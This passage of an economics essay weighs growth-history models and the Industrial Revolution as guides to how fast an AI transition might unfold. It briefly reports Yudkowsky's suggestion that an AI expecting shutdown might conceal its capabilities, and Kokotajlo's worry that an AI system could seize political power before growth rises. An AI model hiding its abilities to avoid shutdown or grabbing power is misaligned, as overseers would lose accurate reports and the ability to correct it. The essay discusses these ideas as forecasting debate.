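The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel and conceded a good deal about the data. By the usual estimates, the world economy grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over that period. Roodman's series shows only 49-fold growth, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth before AD 1. That is close enough to the estimates that there may have been no acceleration.

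Christiano still thought the single curve was the better starting point, because separate exponentials need more parameters. Hanson's preferred version has eight, including a growth rate and a starting size for each mode and two numbers for the changeovers. Roodman's model has four, including one for the size of the shocks. A formula with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit better, so Hanson's smaller errors are weaker evidence for separate exponentials than they seem.

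Separate exponentials also fit the period after 1500 badly. Growth rose from 0.3 percent a year to 1.4, 1.8 and then 4.9 over more than four centuries, whereas a jump from one steady rate to another should have produced only two rates. Christiano considers this the strongest evidence because it comes from the only period with fairly reliable data.

Garfinkel answered that a transition can take centuries, especially when it has to spread from country to country, and that growth during it need not look like the sum of two exponentials. He added that part of the rise had an unusual cause, the spread of maize and potatoes from the Americas. These crops let farmers in Europe and China use land that had grown little before, so population surged without much new technology. The data are also not very good, even after 1500. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed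 by up to 15 percent.

This is a fair defence of the idea of a single transition, but it makes the idea hard to disprove, because the transition can last four hundred years and take almost any shape. Hanson's modes at least yield predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

Garfinkel and Roodman also disagreed about what counts as acceleration. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (a scale effect of 1). Roodman objected that the important question is whether the effect is above zero, because any positive effect makes growth accelerate without limit, though less steeply if the effect is below 1. Garfinkel agreed. His estimate for population up to 1700 ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes 1 but allows both no acceleration and a scale effect almost as large as Roodman's.

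Roodman was open to the idea that growth had sped up in episodes, but he knew of no simple theory that produces such episodes. Taken literally, Hanson's formula implies that industry existed in some minute form 2 million years ago and has been growing at the same rate ever since. Garfinkel pointed to two-sector models, such as Hansen and Prescott's, in which factories stay unused until they become profitable. These models give a reason for one jump but not for a series.

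Hanson suggested a way to combine the single-acceleration and separate-steps readings. A larger economy may offer more chances to discover a new mode of growth, so growth would come in jumps that get closer together as the economy grows. Over a long period, that would look much like a single accelerating curve with noise. The population figures from before 1500 are too poor to tell the two apart.

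### The slowdown since the 1960s

The recent data are far better, and neither reading fits them well. Growth was fastest in the 1960s. The next table compares actual growth in each decade with the rate Roodman's estimates imply for an economy as large as the world's was at the start of that decade.

| Decade | Implied by Roodman's estimates (percent a year) | Actual (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
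| 1960s | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 1970s | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1980s | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1990s | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2000s | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

The implied rate almost tripled, while the actual rate fell by more than a quarter. By 2019 the implied rate was about 7 percent. World growth has since stayed well below that, except during the rebound after the pandemic.

This matters for the date of the explosion. Leaving out the shocks, the time left before output reaches infinity is

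1 / (B × current growth rate)

At 7 percent growth, that is about 26 years, or from 2019 to roughly 2045. At the actual rate of about 3.5 percent, it is about 52 years, or until roughly 2070. If growth stays at 3.5 percent for another decade, the date will be a decade later. The 2047 forecast therefore came from a model in which the economy was already growing twice as fast as it actually was.

Hanson's preferred version has the same problem. Its industrial mode grows by more than 11 percent a year and should still be taking over from the earlier ones. His estimates imply that world growth should have risen from about 4 percent a year in 1960 to about 5.5 percent in 2020. The four-mode sum comes closer, with a doubling time of 15 years. But output has taken about 21 years to double since 1973, and a mode is supposed to grow at a constant rate.

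Christiano counts the slowdown as one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, though he notes that Hanson's model doesn't predict it either.

Falling birth rates are one explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that if new ideas get harder to find, even steady growth needs ever more people looking for them. Accelerating growth needs extra output to produce extra people, and that link broke when richer families began to have fewer children. On this account, the acceleration was real and could resume if extra output produced more researchers in some other way, which is why the argument interests people who study AI.

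The explanation fits total output better than income per head. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* puts growth in income per head in the leading economies at about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Yet Roodman observes that population growth in the United States, which was close to the frontier throughout, fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If population growth drives income growth, American income growth should perhaps have slowed much more than it did. Ideas from other countries may have made up the difference.

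A more radical possibility is that productivity never grew exponentially. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that across countries and periods it rises by roughly equal amounts instead of equal percentages. Its growth rate would then normally fall over time. For example, if productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 percent at first but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200.

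Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The first two increases are within a few decades of 1600 and 1810, the dates Bouscasse and colleagues found in English wages. This supports separate steps, but the percentage growth rate falls between them, so the pattern is no closer to Hanson's constant rates than to Roodman's curve.

### What each reading implies about the next transition

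Suppose acceleration resumed from 3.5 percent a year with Roodman's scale effect. Growth would be about 5 percent after world output doubled once, about 7.5 percent after it doubled twice, and about 11 percent after it doubled three times. It would pass 30 percent after about 46 years, and for the first 34 of those years it would be below 10 percent. Shocks could make the path shorter or longer, but people would probably see unusually fast growth in the national accounts for decades before it became explosive.

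A jump to a new growth mode could give much less warning. In Hanson's example, a mode in which output doubles every 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the world's growth rate by 6 percent, from 3.5 percent to about 3.7 percent. The year before, the effect is less than a tenth as large. Yet by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between 2 million BC and 2040.

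Under this reading, the warning sign would be a small part of the economy growing far faster than the rest. Hanson found one possible precedent in scientific journals, whose number doubled every 15 years from about 1750, while world output took about a century to double. In 1998 he could point to computer hardware, which was doubling every year or two. But he acknowledges that almost all such fast-growing activities slow down once they reach the limits of the wider economy, so this test would give many false alarms.

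AI Impacts, a research group, checked whether past accelerations came with warning. For each doubling of world output, they looked for an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long. They found two apparent cases with no such precedent, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC. Roodman's figures also show output doubling in that millennium, after failing to double over the previous six millennia. If farming was a new mode of growth, one would expect a sudden change like this, but the figures for those years are among the least reliable in the record.

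Neither reading makes rapid growth this century look absurd. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that a new growth mode could transform the economy about as quickly as continuous acceleration would, though the case is somewhat weaker because modes may not follow a regular pattern. Garfinkel similarly concedes that someone who knew only that growth has jumped twice in human history might reasonably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent.

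Two jumps provide almost no evidence about when a third would come, however, and the record is also compatible with no third jump. One reader of Garfinkel's essay suggested that the stock of transformative inventions may be limited and that people may have made most of them in the past two hundred years, in which case growth will fade as they run out. Roodman, whose model implies that an explosion is all but certain, also gives significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are already in the past.

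## What the Industrial Revolution suggests about the speed of an AI transition

Modern humans appeared about 100,000 years ago, and "for the next 99,800 years or so, nothing happened". *Thoughts by a non economist on AI and economics*, an essay on LessWrong, opens with this summary by the economist Steven Landsburg. Put that way, the history seems to support an argument that AI could transform the economy suddenly:

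1. People's natural ability barely changed between the last ice age and James Watt.
2. Sustained growth began only when north-western Europe added a few missing conditions, such as deep coal mines, experiments with vacuums and a habit of trying to improve things.
3. A small addition can therefore release a large and fast change.
4. AI may also lack only a few things, so its effects on the economy could arrive with little warning.

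### From an accidental date to a sudden change

The claim about natural ability is probably true of individuals, but what a society can do also depends on how many people it has and what they have learned. By 1700 the world had far more people than at the end of the ice age, and some of them had printing, clocks and cannon. Someone with Watt's talent in 8000 BC would have had no metal for a cylinder. The comparison with AI is also poor, because developers keep making their models more capable, while human brains stayed much the same between the ice age and the Industrial Revolution.

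The Industrial Revolution depended on many conditions that had earlier been missing. Newcomen's engine needed deep coal mines, skills learned from casting cannon, and probably Guericke's experiments with vacuums. The melted solder that is said to have let cold water into the cylinder was a tiny addition, but it worked only because the other conditions were already in place. Most additions, such as coke smelting in Song China, had much smaller effects.

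A cause that builds up slowly can look like a sudden trigger if it has no effect until it passes a threshold. In Hansen and Prescott's model, a factory method that improves by 0.5 percent a year can take 600 years to become profitable. Ten years before that point, its goods would still cost about 5 percent too much, so nobody would use it. A historian who looked only at factories would see none for six centuries and then a new industry, even though the method had improved at the same rate throughout. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which is sceptical of a future growth explosion, accepts that the Industrial Revolution may have been a "phase transition" of roughly this kind.

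*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. The year its IQ goes from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Its effect on society is sudden even though its IQ grows at a steady rate, so slow preparation does not guarantee a slow transition.

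How fast a takeoff proceeds is a separate question from whether its date was an accident. A hazard rate describes how long a society is likely to wait for a takeoff, not how fast the economy grows afterwards. Newcomen may have found the cold-water jet by luck, but steam then added almost nothing to British productivity growth for more than a century. Luck played a much smaller part in the date of the railways, because locomotives required compact high-pressure engines, and railways spread across Britain within about twenty years.

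The argument does support the more modest claim that a large ability can go unused for a very long time. For tens of thousands of years before they had an industrial economy, people had brains capable of running one. Writers on AI call such unused potential an overhang. Paul Christiano argues that overhangs arise where there has been no pressure to develop an ability. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight.

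If Howes is right that the habit of improvement was rare, few people before the eighteenth century were looking for ways to raise output. AI companies search hard for anything that makes their models more useful, so they are less likely to overlook an easy change with enormous effects. An overhang could still build up among their customers if laws, habits or a lack of equipment stop people from using what the models can already do.

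### Gradual but much faster

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated how fast an AI transition would be. Hanson expected it to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which inventions built on one another over decades or centuries, with no single moment when industrialisation happened. Yudkowsky thought AI would take between a few hours and a few years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

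Christiano later argued for a gradual takeoff. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. His main reason is that before anyone can build an extremely useful machine, someone can usually build a slightly worse one that is still useful. He gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

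Even a gradual takeoff would be fast. An economy that doubles in four years is growing by 19 percent a year, nearly four times as fast as the world economy grew in the 1960s, its fastest decade. Christiano has described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Steam had its greatest effect on British growth about 80 years after Watt's patent. At 10 times the speed, that delay would be eight years, long enough for governments to do a good deal. At 100 times the speed, it would be about ten months, and they could do very little in that time.

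The British record fits the gradual view quite well. By Broadberry's growth rates, total output took about ninety years to double from 1700. At the early nineteenth-century rate, it would double in about 34 years, so growth did not leap from near-stagnation to the faster rate. Halperin describes growth in output per head as rising in stages, from 0.01 percent a year to 0.1 percent around 1750, 1 percent around 1870 and 2 percent today. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plotted world output against doubling times and found the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend, though it calls its analysis very crude.

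Growth can accelerate smoothly without giving people a clear warning. Malthus and Ricardo still expected stagnation after decades of machine spinning. People living through a gradual AI takeoff would have much better statistics, but they would still have to decide whether two or three years of fast growth were a boom or the start of something larger.

Yudkowsky rejects the comparison because people of roughly constant ability did the inventing in every earlier transition. His example is computer chips, whose transistor density used to double about every eighteen months. That pace reflected how quickly human engineers could think. A mind running a million times faster could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why it should still need eighteen months to double the density. Christiano answers that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is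 great at it, so research should speed up in stages.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the stages would show up in economic output. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology worked, and an AI that expected people to shut it down might hide how capable it was. Output would then look normal until very late, even if the underlying progress was smooth.

He is right that British growth rates are a poor guide to how fast a non-human inventor could work. But thinking time explains only part of the British delay. Faster thought might have produced the theory of heat long before 1850, and with it better engines. It would have done less to win over the mill owners who kept their waterwheels because water was cheap, or to shorten the time it took to dig mines and lay track.

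Among other comparisons, Yudkowsky prefers the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Bitcoin and the evolution of humans from apes, all of which he sees as sudden. Christiano prefers chess programs, ships and world output, which improved fairly smoothly. The essay calls this exchange "reference class tennis", because there are enough comparisons to support any conclusion. The Industrial Revolution is more useful for identifying what might slow a transition down than for deciding which of them is right.

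### Power can shift before output does

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks output is the wrong thing to watch. He worries most about the point after which people can no longer prevent a catastrophe, and argues that it could come before AI noticeably raises growth. He cites European conquest as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was growing by only about 0.4 percent a year. Cortés had conquered Mexico in just two years. An AI system, or a group of people using one, might similarly win a political struggle before most businesses adopt the technology.

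One reader replied that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39 percent from 1500 to 1700, and 0.76 percent from 1700 to 1820. Kokotajlo accepted that the history supported his argument less than he had thought. But the reader's figures for Spain help his case, because Spain had conquered far more than Britain by 1700, yet its population growth had risen only from 0.11 to 0.13 percent a year.

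The conquests show that power can come before fast economic growth. They are weaker evidence about early industrial technology, because the conquerors relied on sailing ships, guns, local allies and, in the Americas, the diseases they brought. A closer parallel would be a country that gained decisive power from steam engines before steam had much effect on its output, but Britain in 1780 was not an example of this.

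### Replacing labour as Britain replaced land

*Explosive growth from substitution* compares causes instead of growth rates. In its account, towns and workshops grew from 1600 to 1800, but a shortage of land limited their growth. Then steam and coal let producers use much less land, and growth accelerated sharply. Labour is the scarce input today. The essay likens the two centuries before steam to the years from 1970 to 2022, when the software industry grew but the economy still depended on workers.

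Whether AI could have the same effect depends on how much of the economy AI services come to make up and how much labour those services need, both of which are unknown. If AI made up the whole economy and needed no workers, population size would no longer limit output.

Many people track the growth of the AI industry, but according to the essay nobody has seriously estimated how much labour it uses. The essay proposes measuring the labour share of the whole AI supply chain, or the part of the value of AI services that ends up as wages. This would include the wages of people who write the applications, design and make the chips, build the data centres and generate the electricity. Researchers could study each stage separately, without guessing what future AI will be able to do. A falling share would be a sign that AI was becoming independent of labour. In the economy as a whole, the labour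 share has not fallen much in the 2020s.

A textbook growth model gives an idea of how far it would have to fall. If people reinvest a constant fraction of output, output per worker eventually grows at the rate

g = a / s

where a is the growth rate of productivity and s is labour's share of output. The formula has this shape because machines can multiply as output grows but workers cannot, so the less production depends on workers, the less they hold it back. With productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year, the results are:

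| Labour's share of output | Long-run growth of output per worker (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2 |
| 32% | 3.75 |
| 12% | 10 |
| 6% | 20 |

The importance of land in British production fell by almost half between the eighteenth century and 1860. In the second row, labour's share falls by the same proportion, and growth is still below 4 percent. Explosive growth would require replacing labour much more completely than Britain replaced land. However, growth could be higher during the replacement, and AI might also raise productivity growth.

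Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give reasons to expect faster growth than the table implies. If companies can add AI workers as easily as they add machines, they can use rising output to buy more AI workers, whose ideas raise output again. That would restore the loop between population and ideas that falling birth rates broke. They also argue that the number of AI workers could grow quickly, and that automating many tasks within a few years would produce a burst of extra output. They weigh these arguments against nine counterarguments, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend.

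Labour may be harder to replace than land was. Land mostly supplied food, fodder, fuel and fibre, and coal could replace much of that. People do thousands of different jobs, and spending on some of the least automated work, such as health care, tends to rise as countries get richer. The essay on substitution accepts this and does not claim that labour would be replaced quickly.

### Fifteen times faster, or 2.8 percent a year?

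People who expect explosive growth often point out that a forecast of modern growth would have sounded just as absurd in the 1700s. Clancy (2026) examines this comparison in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* Output per head in the UK grew by about 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652, and by about 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913. This roughly 15-fold acceleration makes a further 10-fold one, to about 20 percent a year, seem less strange.

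Clancy thinks the ratio is misleading because growth started so close to zero. Ten times 0.07 percent is only 0.7 percent, and a good harvest could easily raise a farming economy's output by more than that. So years with ten times the average growth were fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began, but they are much rarer today.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that growth before 1650 had a standard deviation (its typical swing from year to year) of 5 percentage points. Growth would then have exceeded 0.7 percent in about 45 percent of years. If growth today averages 2 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, a year of 20 percent growth is nine standard deviations above the average, and ordinary variation would practically never produce one.

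Clancy therefore measures the acceleration against these yearly swings. The calculation works roughly like this:

new growth rate = current rate + σ₂ × (1.02 − 0.07) / σ₁

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of yearly growth before the Industrial Revolution and σ₂ is the standard deviation today. Clancy finds that an equivalent acceleration would raise growth in the leading economies to about 2.8 percent a year, which is clearly faster than today but far less than ten times faster.

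The best reply is that yearly swings are the wrong measure. A good harvest raises growth in one year and usually lowers it in the next, so it doesn't signal lasting growth. Output per head rose by about 90 percent between 1850 and 1913, growing at 1.02 percent a year. At 0.07 percent a year, it would have risen by less than 5 percent. Someone in 1700 had lived through many good years but had never seen a country where each generation was much richer than the last.

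Averaging growth over half a century smooths out the effect of good and bad harvests, and Clancy's conclusion holds up better than one might expect. English output per head had grown by about 0.8 percent a year after the Black Death and again in the late seventeenth century, so fifty years of growth at 1 percent would have been only slightly faster than what had come before. Unlike in those earlier periods, growth then continued, and it did so while the population was rising fast. Modern growth, by contrast, is very steady over long periods. Halperin notes that running water, electricity, cars and computers all arrived without moving American income per head far from its trend of 2 percent a year. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, also find the steadiness since 1870 remarkable.

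However, neither yardstick measures what a new technology can do. Past variation shows how surprising 20 percent growth would be if the economy kept working as it does now, but an economy that no longer depended on human labour would work differently. Clancy's calculation is a good answer to anyone who treats the factor of 15 as evidence in itself, though it does not establish an upper limit on growth.

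Britain itself never sustained 2.8 percent growth. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, puts total output growth at 2.3 percent a year in the strongest period, when Dickens and Marx were writing in London. Growth in the United States averaged 2.2 percent from 2000 to 2025. Mokyr reports that some historians have wanted to drop the term "Industrial Revolution", partly because it suggests a change as abrupt as the French Revolution. If AI literally repeated the Industrial Revolution, growth would be so close to the recent American rate that most Americans would not notice the difference.

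The historian Adam Tooze is suspicious of comforting thoughts about AI. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that people who face great uncertainty tend to reach for episodes with reassuring endings, such as the Allies' defeat of fascism or the superpowers' management of the nuclear arms race. The Industrial Revolution is not among his examples, but it could be. The hand spinners' descendants became rich, but the spinners themselves did not, and many workers in southern England grew poorer. The good outcome for later generations is also weak evidence that an AI transition will end well, since AI could replace the labour that workers have always had to sell.

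### Capability and output

Much of the disagreement about speed comes from confusing what AI can do with how much the economy produces. Either can rise suddenly without the other doing so, and the current evidence on the two looks very different.

AI capability is growing extremely fast. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. They estimate that AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year after adjusting for quality, partly by tracking how much developers pay for access to a model of a given standard. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that the capabilities explosion technologists predicted is already happening, and link to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, a result about the equations of fluid flow.

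Growth in the wider economy has been ordinary. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, reports that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, grew 0.2 percent over the year. In the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year. Frey's figures are about a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so the figures are better evidence of a delay than of the size of the eventual effect.

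Falling prices are part of the reason output can grow twentyfold in a year and leave so little trace. If spending on computing grows 2.4-fold and quality-adjusted output grows 21-fold, the computing cost of each unit of output falls by almost 90 percent. An answer that becomes ten times cheaper does not become ten times more useful to the person who asked for it. AI output is also hard to measure because the national accounts spread it across many industries. Korinek and McKelvey are trying to build an "AI GDP" that brings it together.

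In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, Coyle (2026) shows how falling prices shrank earlier technologies as a share of the economy. Europe's scribes produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year in the fifteenth century, and within fifty years of Gutenberg's press, printers were producing millions of books. Printing now makes up only 0.5 percent of British output, though a scribe might have expected it to drive growth from then on. People had to work for three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light in the mid-nineteenth century, and for less than half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is only about 2 percent of British output, even though almost nothing would function without it. Once people can meet a need cheaply, they spend their money on something else, and growth depends on how fast that improves.

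Coyle expects spending to shift towards trust, relationships and things made by people. That is plausible if AI remains like electricity, which made many tasks cheap but left people to do the rest. It is less convincing if AI and robots can also do most of the work that people would move into. It is hard to guess how much of that work customers would still want a human to do, and printing and electricity don't provide much evidence.

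Technology executives and researchers have forecast very fast growth. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer we expect to be in 15 years. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than double digits, although they stress that the uncertainty is enormous.

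For double-digit growth, they argue, all of the following would have to happen:

- Companies automate work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
- Firms invest in the new production, and somebody can afford to buy it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

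British experience mostly supports doubts about fast, economy-wide automation. Some ninety years after Hargreaves began work on the spinning jenny, textiles, metals and machine-making still employed fewer than one worker in seven. Steam was a general-purpose technology. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts such technologies with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers. Steam was useful in many industries, but it spread slowly because engineers had to adapt it to each one. AI can reach anyone with a computer, so it should spread much faster through office work, but it has no such advantage in building houses or laying cables.

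The list may be too strict. Moll and Imas show that a standard growth model can produce a short explosion when capital replaces labour, and this may not also require explosive progress in research. They have bet that American output per head will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. If growth reached 12 percent, they would still win the bet, even though growth that fast would prove their main argument wrong.

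The Industrial Revolution is least useful as a guide to the automation of research. British inventors could not make more inventors, and engineers' share of patents took about eighty years to rise from almost nothing to a fifth. An AI company can run another thousand copies of a model as soon as it has the chips. But making and running chips requires factories, power stations and data centres, which take time to build. The essay on substitution therefore predicts that even very fast progress in software will affect growth gradually. How gradually depends largely on whether AI can also speed up construction and manufacturing, where progress in Britain took generations.
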